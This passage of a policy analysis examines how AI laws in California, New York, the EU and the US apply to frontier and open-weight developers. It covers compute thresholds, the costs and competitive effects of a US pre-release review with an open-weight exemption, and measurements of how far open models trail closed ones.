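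In *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), published in October, the law firm Orrick warned of "scope creep". It expected California's computing threshold to cover more developers as chips improved and investment continued. It now seems that the threshold can also miss frontier models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), published on 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some of those models advanced the frontier.

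SB 53 counts the computing power used for initial training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. Anthropic's figure also includes these later stages, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong that cites a clarification by the company's Sam McCandlish. So these Claude models are not "frontier models" under SB 53, and the law does not require Anthropic to publish risk assessments for them.

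Anthropic is probably still a large frontier developer. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply to the post that the statement is consistent with the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10²⁶ operations. One such model brings the company under the law, but the company has to report only on releases of models above the threshold.

A computing threshold can even favour an incumbent, because a developer with better training methods needs fewer operations to reach a given level of ability. An efficient incumbent might stay below 10²⁶ operations while a less efficient challenger exceeds that number with an equally capable model. The challenger would then have the additional duties, whether or not it published the weights. It is unclear how often this will happen, since many challengers have less computing power than the incumbents.

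Outsiders can do little to check who is over the threshold. Our World in Data notes that about half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database have no figure for computing power, and that many of these are the newest leading models. Kaplan writes that public estimates for Claude have typically been too high. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra may also be too high, but it would have to be more than nine times too high for the model to fall below California's threshold.

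The European line of 10²⁵ operations is less exposed to this problem. A model trained with slightly under 10²⁶ is still well above it, and the Commission can also designate models that fall below it. The margin may be shrinking, though, since Anthropic says many of its models used "considerably less" than 10²⁶.

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions so that they apply to models at the frontier. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law covers them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Computing power is a simple test that developers can plan for, but verification is a clear weakness. The definitions may soon matter more, because the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*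 (2026) announces next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight. Heavier duties would increase the advantage for developers that an inaccurate definition wrongly leaves out.

### Three developers under each law

Suppose three American developers offer their models in the EU, California and New York. Two are large, each with $10 billion in annual revenue and a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. One of these keeps its model closed, and the other publishes the weights. The third developer is small, with $50 million in revenue and an open model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ operations. Both open developers give the weights away under a licence that meets the European conditions.

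Only the export rule treats the two large developers very differently. The American framework would too if their models were advanced enough for review. The small developer has duties only in Europe. If its next model took 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, it would normally have the same kinds of duties there as the large developers, but would still have none under the laws of California or New York.

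| Law | Large closed developer | Large open developer | Small open developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | All duties for general-purpose models, plus those for systemic risk | The same; openness brings no relief | Copyright policy and training summary |
| California, SB 53 | Safety framework, risk summaries for each frontier model, incident reports | The same, but no need to secure weights after publishing them | None |
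| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much as in California, plus a disclosure statement and a share of the office's costs | The same as for the closed developer, with the same relief for published weights | None |
| US export rule of January 2025 (rescinded) | Licence to send weights to many countries, unless someone has published a model trained with more operations | None for published weights | None for published weights |

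## Add up what review costs and what it gives

A developer whose closed model meets the American framework's conditions can expect to hand it over for up to 30 days before release. Developers of open models avoid that wait and the staff time and uncertainty that come with it. They also miss any benefits of review, such as contacts with officials or a reputation for having passed a government test. How much the exemption helps challengers depends on how the burdens they avoid compare with the benefits they miss, and on whether their models would otherwise have faced review.

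### Delay, staff and uncertainty

The best-documented delay, for GPT-5.6, lasted only 13 days. According to Reuters' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT‑5.6* (2026), OpenAI had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities before the limited launch, so the 13 days don't include all the preparation. Partners could use the model during the delay, so OpenAI did not lose all its sales. The case predates the framework, though, and reviews may now take longer.

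A delay counts against review only if the lab would otherwise have released the model sooner. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because its own researchers had concerns. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar". If a lab needs a month for its own safety work, the government can test the model during that month, and the review adds little or no delay.

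Reviews by several governments can take longer if they have to happen one after another. The White House wants to examine new OpenAI and Anthropic models before Britain's AI Security Institute tests them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). If the American review took 30 days and the British tests took 14, for example, the two would take 44 days in sequence but 30 side by side. A lab could release its model without waiting for the British results, but it would lose the chance to fix beforehand any problems the testers found.

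Staff costs are harder to estimate because reporters' accounts of the framework give no prices. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reads those accounts as suggesting that a company's own employees would have limited access to the model during the review. If so, the review could also slow the company's other work, since labs use unreleased models internally.

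Uncertainty adds to the cost of review. Altman told OpenAI's staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" for GPT-5.6, according to McNeal's *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (2026). A company in that position cannot promise a launch date or easily decide how much computing capacity to rent for the launch. Suppose four reviews in five take 30 days and the fifth takes 90. The average is 42 days, but a cautious company would not promise customers access before day 90.

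### What 30 days do to a four-month lead

Suppose a closed lab finishes a model on day 0 and, without a review, would release it that day. An open-weight rival publishes an equally good model on day 120, roughly the four-month average gap that Epoch AI has found since January. The lab then has an exclusive period of 120 days, during which customers cannot get an equally good open model.

With a 30-day review, the lab releases its model on day 30. If the rival's progress doesn't depend on that release, the rival still publishes on day 120, and the lab's exclusive period shrinks from 120 days to 90. But if the rival needs the released model to catch up, for instance because it trains on the model's outputs, its 120 days start on day 30. It then publishes on day 150, and the exclusive period stays at 120 days.

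Most rivals are probably somewhere in between. Let L be the capability lag, R the length of the review, and s the share of the delay that passes on to the rival, from 0 for an independent rival to 1 for one that depends entirely on the release:

exclusive period = L − (1 − s) × R

If s is one half, a 30-day review shortens the exclusive period from 120 days to 105. Interconnects says distillation helps Chinese developers but is not a complete solution, which suggests that s is above 0 and well below 1, though nobody has measured it.

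The lab's previous model stays on sale during the review, so an open rival does not automatically take the lead. Suppose the lab finishes a new model every 90 days, and 30 days after each one is finished, an independent open rival matches the previous one. With a 30-day review, the new model goes on sale that same day, so the lab always sells a better model than any open one. With a 60-day review, customers could get an open model as good as the lab's best on sale for 30 days of every 90.

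| Length of review | Exclusive period if the rival is independent | Exclusive period if the rival depends on the release | Days in each 90-day cycle when an independent open rival is level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 days | 120 days | 0 |
| 30 days | 90 days | 120 days | 0 |
| 60 days | 60 days | 120 days | 30 |
| 90 days | 30 days | 120 days | 60 |

On these assumptions, lengthening a review from 30 to 60 days does more for challengers than introducing the 30-day review did. The result is sensitive to the lab's pace, since a lab that finished a model every 60 days would stay ahead even with a 60-day review. (Amodei has proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, but before a much stronger model helps to build the next one, not before it goes on sale.)

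A constant review delay does not add up across releases. If a lab finishes models on days 0, 90, 180 and 270 and each needs a 30-day review, it releases them on days 30, 120, 210 and 300. The releases are still 90 days apart, and the fourth is 30 days late, just like the first. If the lab had a 120-day lead over an independent rival, that lead falls to 90 days and stays there.

The delay would accumulate if each review also held up work on the next model. In the extreme case, all such work stops for 30 days, so the lab needs 120 days per model instead of 90. Each release then slips a further 30 days, and by the fourth, which is 120 days late, an independent rival has caught up completely. The real effect would be far smaller, because engineers could keep working with older models and on tasks that need no model. But for an incumbent, the limits on its own staff's access may matter more than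 the length of the review.

### What the delay costs in revenue

Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026). That is about $185 million a day, or $5.5 billion in 30 days. Most of this revenue would continue during a review, because Anthropic would still be selling its existing models. A review would cost it only the extra revenue the new model would have brought in.

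Nobody outside the company knows how much that is, so any estimate needs assumptions:

- revenue continues at the third-quarter pace;
- a new model raises total revenue by 5% in the low case and 20% in the high case, starting on the day it goes on sale;
- without the new model, customers do not buy anything extra from Anthropic during the review, and they do not make up for it afterwards.

A 30-day delay then costs about $280 million to $1.1 billion, a 60-day delay $550 million to $2.2 billion, and a 90-day delay $830 million to $3.3 billion. The 5% and 20% figures are guesses, and the cost changes in proportion to them.

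Anthropic's growth gives a rough upper limit on what reviews cost. Its revenue rose about 47% from the second quarter to the third. If all of that growth had come from new models and reviews had delayed all of it by 30 days, third-quarter revenue would have been about 12% lower, a loss of $2 billion. The true cost should be lower, because some of the growth surely came from new customers for existing models.

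The company may also lose less profit than revenue, because a model that is not on sale needs no computing power to serve customers. But the company saves little if it has already rented the computers and cannot use them for anything else.

A challenger does not necessarily gain what an incumbent loses. If review delays a new Claude model, Anthropic's customers can keep using the current one or buy from OpenAI or Google, whose new models face the same review. A delay that affects all three has little effect on competition among them. Some money may move to open models, but probably only from customers who already find those models almost good enough.

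### Why a fixed cost weighs more on a small firm

The paperwork and staff time for a review are mostly fixed costs, meaning they don't depend on how much a firm sells. Testing a model takes about as much work whether a thousand people use it or a billion. Suppose 20 employees spend two months on a review and each costs the company $1 million a year. The review would cost about $3.3 million. Anthropic took in that much in less than half an hour in the third quarter. For a start-up with $50 million in annual revenue, it would be nearly 7% of that revenue.

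Salop and Scheffman argued in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that this difference can make regulation attractive to a large firm. A firm that cuts its prices to drive out competitors loses money while it waits for them to leave. Raising their costs can pay immediately, even if none leave, because competitors with higher costs produce less and the market price rises. One of their examples is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals at almost no cost to the dominant firm.

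In their model, one dominant firm faces many small ones. The strategy is profitable if, at the dominant firm's current output, the market price rises by more than the dominant firm's own average cost. Suppose a rule adds $1 to the small firms' cost of serving a million tokens, which raises the price by 60 cents. The dominant firm gains if the rule adds less than 60 cents to its own cost. If customers would rather go without than pay more, the price hardly rises and the strategy fails.

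Salop and Scheffman's model concerns costs that grow with output. *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* (Hviid and Olczak, 2015) shows that higher fixed costs can also exclude competitors, even when the firm behind the increase pays as much as they do or more. In a standard model of competition, for example, one firm alone might earn $900 million before fixed costs, while two firms would earn $400 million each. With fixed costs of $300 million per firm, each of the two makes a profit of $100 million. If a new rule raises those costs to $400 million, neither makes a profit, and one leaves. The remaining firm then makes a profit of $500 million, five times what it made before the rule.

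The result holds only if the firm that wants the rule is the one that stays. Hviid and Olczak argue that its rivals would expect it to stay, since a firm planning to leave would have no reason to push for higher costs. In practice, the firm that stays is likely to be the one with more money or more patient investors.

A review without an exemption could hurt small developers in this way, but the staff costs alone seem too small to do it. A challenger that can afford to train a model at the frontier can presumably find another $3.3 million. Waiting could hurt it more. A start-up that spends $20 million a month more than it earns, and needs the new model to earn more, has to raise roughly another $20 million to get through a 30-day review.

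With the exemption, the American review has the opposite effect, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google bear the cost and open-weight challengers do not. A new developer that reaches the frontier with a closed model is not exempt, so the theory of raising rivals' costs still applies to it. Incumbents that wanted to use review against open-weight challengers would first have to get the exemption removed.

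### Evidence from the EU's privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018, gives some idea of what happens when a costly rule applies to large and small firms alike. It restricts how companies use personal data and sets fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the outside firms that supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics and other services. They scanned more than 27,000 popular websites, appearing as a French visitor, once just before the GDPR deadline and 13 times over the following six months. A week after the deadline, the average site used 12.4 suppliers, down 15% from 14.5. The GDPR is the likely cause, because three quarters of the drop came within days of the deadline.

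The websites mostly dropped small suppliers. Johnson and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. The index rose 17%, from 146 to 171, and in advertising it rose 25%. Among sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's and then dropped one, 98.9% kept Google. Without Google and Facebook, concentration would have fallen by about 6%.

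Even after the rise, the index was low. American regulators at the time called a market highly concentrated only if its index was above 2,500. But Johnson and colleagues defined the market broadly, which may make it look more competitive than it was. The overall rise in concentration had disappeared by the end of 2018. Among the four largest categories of supplier, only advertising was still more concentrated than before the GDPR, by 6%. The study has no control group, because the GDPR also changed how websites treated visitors outside Europe. Its findings for the first week are therefore much more reliable than those for the end of the year, when other changes in a fast-moving industry could have hidden a lasting effect.

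Two studies of firms' costs and profits also suggest that the burden fell more heavily on small companies. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) compares European firms with similar American ones, using seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the European firms were storing 26% less data than the American ones. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the law raised the cost of data by 22% on average, by 29% for the smallest fifth of firms and by 14% for the largest. But data is a small part of most firms' spending, so total production costs rose by only 0.1% to 0.6%, depending on the industry.

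Frey and Presidente (2024), in *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, compared about 277,000 companies outside the EU according to how much they sold to European consumers. Profits at the more exposed technology firms fell by 2.1% while their sales did not change, which points to higher costs rather than lost customers. Smaller companies bore most of the burden, and the effect faded after a year. Frey and Presidente do not claim that the GDPR caused all of this.

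Some of the disadvantage came from not knowing how to comply. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a systematic review, describes a study of 15 British technology start-ups that often misdirected their compliance efforts and needed guidance from the authorities. Small AI developers could have the same trouble with a framework they are not allowed to read.

These findings are about a rule that small firms could not avoid, so they are relevant to what might happen to small developers if the American review applied to them. They suggest a real but modest disadvantage, much of it temporary. They offer little evidence of how much a review that applies only to the leaders would help everyone else. The comparison is also loose because the GDPR imposes continuing duties on almost every business that handles Europeans' data, while the American review happens once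 per model and affects only a few companies.

### When the exemption saves a developer anything

Suppose again that review delays a closed model by 30 days and an independent open rival matches it on day 120. If the rival is below the framework's capability threshold, it needs no review and can be released that day with or without the exemption. If it is above the threshold, the exemption spares it a 30-day review. Without the exemption, it would be released on day 150, and the incumbent would get back its full 120 days of exclusivity.

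Below the threshold, the exemption is redundant, and any help challengers get comes from the incumbents' delay. Above it, the exemption saves up to 30 days per model and avoids the staff costs and uncertainty of review.

Officials have not clearly defined "state-of-the-art", so an open model four months behind the leaders could be above or below the threshold for review. If officials review any model that matches the best one from six months earlier, the open model would be above the threshold and would benefit from the exemption. If they look back only three months, it would be below.

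The four-month gap also understates how far American open-weight developers are behind, since the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Even Amazon's Ergo is further behind the leaders than Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the exemption would save Amazon, Meta or Nvidia time only if officials defined the frontier fairly broadly.

The exemption could still affect decisions about future models. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests that the administration exempted open-weight models to encourage American companies to build more of them. A company planning a frontier model for next year might choose to publish the weights partly to avoid review. But it would have to expect the exemption to last, and within days of telling companies about it, officials were reportedly preparing to narrow it.

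### Contacts, early knowledge and the approval label

Companies that take part in the review get to know the officials who run it. They can ask how the rules apply to a particular model and warn officials about requirements that would be expensive or pointless. They may also find early customers among the trusted partners who receive a model before the public does.

They also know the rules earlier, because officials have shown the framework only to selected companies. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued in early September to get the text under the Freedom of Information Act. By the middle of the month, the government had released 132 pages of records. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that almost nobody yet knew what the framework contained.

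Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology lead the coalition that wants the framework published. Its letter of 9 September has 28 signatories, ranging from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen. They accept that officials may have to withhold some parts for security reasons, but want the standards, requirements and structure to be public. They argue that sharing the framework only with the largest companies disadvantages smaller and open-source labs and could lead to regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the firms they regulate.

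The letter contains no evidence that any of this has happened, and none of the well-known AI developers signed it. The complaint about secrecy also has more to do with developers' size than their openness. According to Nolan, the companies at the August meeting included Meta and Nvidia, which both publish open-weight models. A small developer of closed models probably knew as little as a small open-weight developer.

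Nolan also reports that smaller and open-source labs worry customers will prefer closed models that are "government-approved". Companies working with open weights do not know whether they could submit a model even if they wanted to.

Such a label would matter only if buyers knew which models had passed, cared about the result and changed what they bought. It is doubtful that they would even know which models had passed, because the framework is unpublished and an administration official has denied that the government grants permission for releases at all. The review covers a model's ability to find and exploit security flaws, so a hospital or a bank would learn little from it about whether the model will do its work reliably. Neither the coalition nor Nolan names a buyer who chose a model because it had passed, and no such case seems to have been reported since.

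The GDPR study gives the worry some indirect support. Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may have kept large suppliers partly because those suppliers seemed legally safer. But the websites faced legal risk themselves, and the French regulator later fined a newspaper's site €50,000 over its use of cookies. As far as anyone has reported, the American framework puts no duty on customers, so a company that uses an unreviewed open model has no similar reason to fear a penalty.

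The label would become a more serious disadvantage if a federal agency, an insurer or a bank regulator began asking whether a model had been reviewed. If even one large buyer required the review, that could hurt an exempt developer more than a 30-day wait would.

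## Measure how far open models trail closed ones

The estimates of what a closed lab loses to a review assumed that an open model catches up with a closed one after 120 days. Published measurements of this lag range from about two months to ten, and some of the widest disagreements are about a single model. A 30-day review takes away almost half of a closed lab's exclusive period if an independent rival is 64 days behind, but about an eighth if the rival is eight months behind.

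### How to count the days

An open model's lag is the number of days between its release and that of the first closed model on sale to score at least as high on the same test. Raschka measures it with the Progress Index, a combined score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on one scale. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337, level with Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier, on 1 September. Customers could buy Kimi K3.1 Pro through Moonshot's API from 23 October, so for them the lag was 52 days.

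The lag also depends on when it is measured. By 3 December no open model had beaten Kimi K3.1 Pro, and its lag had grown to 93 days. By then the leading closed model was Claude Fable 5.2, with a score of 368. An open leader's lag is smallest on the day of its release and grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. Suppose open developers set a new record every 90 days, each time with a model that is 64 days behind. The lag would climb from 64 days to 154 before falling back, and would average 109 days, so measuring it only on release days would understate the average by 45 days.

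A launch-day figure can also hide how long an earlier closed model went unmatched. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, and Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, scored below it on the Progress Index. If no other open model matched it sooner, Fable 5 had no open equal until Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook it 148 days after its release. Those 148 days are at least as relevant to judging competition as the 64, because during them Anthropic's customers had no open model as good as the one they were paying for.

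### Public tests give a lag of two to six months

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months.

The size of the lag depends on what Epoch means by "significantly". Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. That rule is generous to open models. If Epoch had required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag would have been six months. Epoch estimated a score of 152 for Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in April, but with a wide range of 148 to 159, which included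 the score of GPT-5.5, then one of the best closed models.

Open models trailed by 8 points on average, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In an earlier analysis covering January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch AI found an average lag of three months and 7 points.

Lags calculated from Artificial Analysis's other combined score, the Intelligence Index, tend to be shorter. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) selects the 23 of 324 open models that beat every earlier open model. The best in June 2026 was Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the shortest lag on record, 2.2 months behind Claude Sonnet 4.6.

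An open model can trail by only a few months and still be noticeably weaker than the best closed one. GLM-5.2 had an index score of 51 when Fable 5, released eight days earlier, had 60. The 3.4-month lag is the time since a closed model first scored as high as GLM-5.2, and the best closed score had risen by nine points in that time. A customer who needs the best available model cares about that nine-point gap.

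Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) approaches the question through the length of tasks. It uses data from METR, a research organisation that estimates how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete half of the time. Mozilla puts the lag at about 4.4 months. At the closed labs' pace, with task length doubling every 5.5 months, this means closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long:

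2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74

When the best closed model can complete a 12-hour task, the best open one would manage a task of about seven hours. Mozilla finds that the length of tasks open models can complete has been doubling faster than for closed models, every 3.9 months. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about eleven months. That projection is unreliable because both rates are estimated from a small number of models, and Mozilla finds that the gap resets with each round of releases.

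### Private tests give a longer one

A model's score on a public test can rise by more than its usefulness does if developers train it on practice tasks that closely resemble the test or fail to remove the test's questions from its training data. A private test is harder to prepare for because outsiders cannot download its questions.

An analysis of 17 benchmarks in the first half of 2026 measured the gap separately on public and private benchmarks. It set thresholds on each benchmark, usually at every 5%, and measured the time between the first closed model passing a threshold and the first open model doing so. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones. Some of the private tests were not completely private, and testers often ran the open models through outside hosts to protect the questions. A badly configured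 host can make a model perform worse than it should, so the private figure may be somewhat too high.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) reached a similar result when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields. It put the model about eight months behind the frontier, level with GPT-5. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose for its own report, the model looked about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old.

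CAISI's method treats models as students in an exam. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates each model's ability from the results, giving the five fields equal weight, and converts it to a scale on which each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

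CAISI, an American agency, committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, which reduces the risk that it picked tests to make a Chinese model look bad. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. The difference between the two accounts probably comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics, scoring 97% against 100% on one competition set. It did much worse on the two tests that are not public. It scored 46% against 79% on the one that measures abstract reasoning, and 44% against 78% on the other, which involves rewriting software in a different programming language.

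Its worst result, 32% against 71%, was on hacking challenges that CAISI took from an existing training platform, so secrecy is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Open models seem to have more trouble with long tasks that require planning, trying things and recovering from mistakes, whether or not anyone could have practised for them.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same model, along with GLM-5.2, on hacking alone. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses 70 short tasks and several "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that the model has to break into step by step. DeepSeek V4 Pro did better on the short tasks than on the ranges, and its lag can be anything from two months to eight depending on the test:

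| Test of DeepSeek V4 Pro | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks DeepSeek chose | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| Intelligence Index, as yaroslavvb counts it | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| Short hacking tasks, AISI | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| Simulated network attack, AISI | Fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| Nine benchmarks in five fields, CAISI | GPT-5 | About 8 months |

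The private tests are probably the better guide for most customers, because their own work is not on any benchmark either. But the public tests come closer to measuring routine coding, so the shorter estimates of the lag may be about right for a company that wants a model for that.

### An average hides weak areas

Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched on 16 July 2026, shows that an open model can lead on one measure and trail on another. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that American AI leaders and policymakers had until then taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. K3 then beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, the part of programming that deals with what users see. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* reports that it came third on the Intelligence Index, behind the same two models, and calls it the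 closest an open model had been to the frontier since DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025.

Even Moonshot's own figures were more mixed than that ranking suggests, and whether K3 had caught up depended on which closed model it was compared with. On the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026).

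K3 was a long way behind in hacking. In a joint assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) had it attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 got to step 17 on average, while the best American models got to 28.5. On another test, the best models took full control of the target program in 20 of 41 cases on average, and K3 did so in none. The two institutes called the results preliminary because they could run only a few of their tests on K3.

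The American review selects models by their cybersecurity ability, so the lag in that area determines when the exemption starts to apply to anyone. That lag is longer than the general one. In October, Epoch AI's Alexander Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open model in this area, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored about as well as closed models had half a year earlier. Visual reasoning is another weak area. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

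The newest result is from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026). On three new ranges with stronger defences, Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5, a closed model from June. No open model had reached that level before. The gap from June to November is about five months, within the 4 to 7 months AISI estimated in July. On the Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind.

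### What the labs have not released

All these measurements start when a closed model goes on sale, but its developer has it for some time before that. GPT-4 came out 218 days after OpenAI finished training it, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) estimate 114 days for Anthropic's Mythos, from an assumed end of training in mid-February to the release of Fable 5 in June.

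Open developers also hold models back, though perhaps not for as long. If Moonshot kept a model for two weeks before release and Anthropic kept one for 114 days, a public lag of 64 days would mean the two companies finished training 164 days apart. Some models are never released. Epoch AI says its own estimate may be too low partly because closed labs may keep their most capable models private for safety, commercial or competitive reasons.

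Unreleased models don't affect which model customers choose today, because nobody can buy them. But an incumbent with a better unreleased model can release it soon after an open rival catches up, so the rival may not stay level for long.

### Bursts, with no steady trend

The gap has sometimes closed quickly and sometimes widened. DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, was 9.8 months behind by yaroslavvb's count, the widest gap in that record. Less than four weeks later DeepSeek released R1, which was 130 days (about 4.3 months) behind according to Raschka. The two figures come from different indexes, but the drop is too large to be explained by that alone. R1 was a reasoning model, one that works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI had introduced the technique with o1-preview in September 2024, and DeepSeek was unusually fast to reproduce it.

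Cloutier and colleagues argue that this is the normal pattern. A closed lab finds a new way to improve models and jumps ahead, then others work out what it did and catch up. They divide the history of language models into three eras, choose benchmarks important in each, and measure how long open models took to match the era's first leading closed model. In the reasoning era it took 8.5 months. In the current era of agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer, Kimi K2.6 overtook Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. They conclude that the time to catch up halves with every era, which implies about 17 months for the first.

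The evidence that closed models jump ahead and open models then catch up is convincing. The evidence that the lag has halved is less so, because it rests on three eras and the result depends on which closed model the count starts from. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on Cloutier and colleagues' tests, and open models needed six months to match it. They also find that R1 fell 12 points short of o1-preview, so the 8.5-month lag runs until DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025. On Raschka's index, the original R1 was already level with o1-preview.

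Even if the lag in months had stayed constant, open models would now be more releases behind. OpenAI and Anthropic have released a new leading model every 51 days on average in the present era, compared with every 213 days in the first era. A four-month lag was less than one release in the first era and is more than two now.

Other long-run measurements disagree about whether the gap is shrinking. AISI found that open models released between January and September 2025 trailed by 6 to 10 months in hacking. The lag had fallen to 4 to 7 months in July 2026 and has roughly held since. The 17-benchmark analysis found that the gap was smallest around the release of R1 and grew afterwards. Doubleword's *Prediction*, a company blog post, followed 18 measures from Artificial Analysis and found that the average lag stayed almost flat at just under five months. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months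 to one or two, while the lag on most other measures had grown. The post's full title forecast a frontier open-source model for 3 December 2026, but by Raschka's count the best open-weight model was 93 days behind on that day.

The launch-day lags of well-known open models show no steady narrowing either:

| Open-weight model | Weights published | Lag on that day, from Raschka |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 days |
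| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 days |

Llama 3.1 did well partly because the closed labs were between major advances in 2024. Cloutier and colleagues point out that OpenAI was then working more on making GPT-4 cheaper and faster than on making it smarter. A short lag can mean that open developers have sped up or that closed ones have paused.

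The gap in points can change within weeks. On 30 April 2026, the best open models were six points behind on the Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). The gap was nine points in June, after Fable 5, and three by 1 September, after Kimi K3. The index changed slightly over these months, so the figures are only roughly comparable. The gap on Epoch's index also narrowed, from an average of eight points early in the year to five on 1 September, according to Mozilla. But by late October, four closed models from three companies had scored 166 or more on that index, compared with GPT-5.5's 158 in April, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Open developers therefore had to gain about eight points in six months just to keep the gap from widening.

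### The exemption came after most of the narrowing

Companies learned of the exemption for open models only on 4 August 2026, and nothing in the June order had given them reason to expect it. The dates therefore do not support crediting the exemption for that year's strong open models.

Most of the narrowing had already happened by then. The timeline in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) puts GLM-5.2 in June and Kimi K3 in July. The gap on the Intelligence Index had fallen from 9.8 months to 3.4 by mid-June, and AISI had published its shorter estimate for hacking in July. The exemption did not yet exist, so it cannot have caused these releases or the narrowing.

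The drop from 95 days for Kimi K3 to 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro came afterwards, but the exemption probably didn't cause that either. The framework doesn't cover Moonshot. And K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training, as Franzen explains, so the most expensive part of the work was finished before August.

The review could have shortened the measured lag, though, by delaying closed models. Suppose Fable 5.1 had been ready on 2 August and spent 30 days in review. Without the review, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have been 94 days behind, almost exactly as far as K3 had been. This is only a possibility, because whether Fable 5.1 went through a review is not publicly known. But from now on, using the lag to judge the policy requires knowing when closed models were finished as well as when they were released.

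The American developers that the exemption does cover have not narrowed the gap with closed models since August. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind when it was released. Four months is too short to plan, train and publish a frontier model in response to a new rule, so this is not evidence that the exemption has failed.

### How soon the exemption could matter

The lag gives a rough date for when the exemption could first spare an American developer a review. That date depends on the threshold, which is classified. Mythos 5 is a reasonable guess, since the government considered Anthropic's Mythos models dangerous enough to restrict in June.

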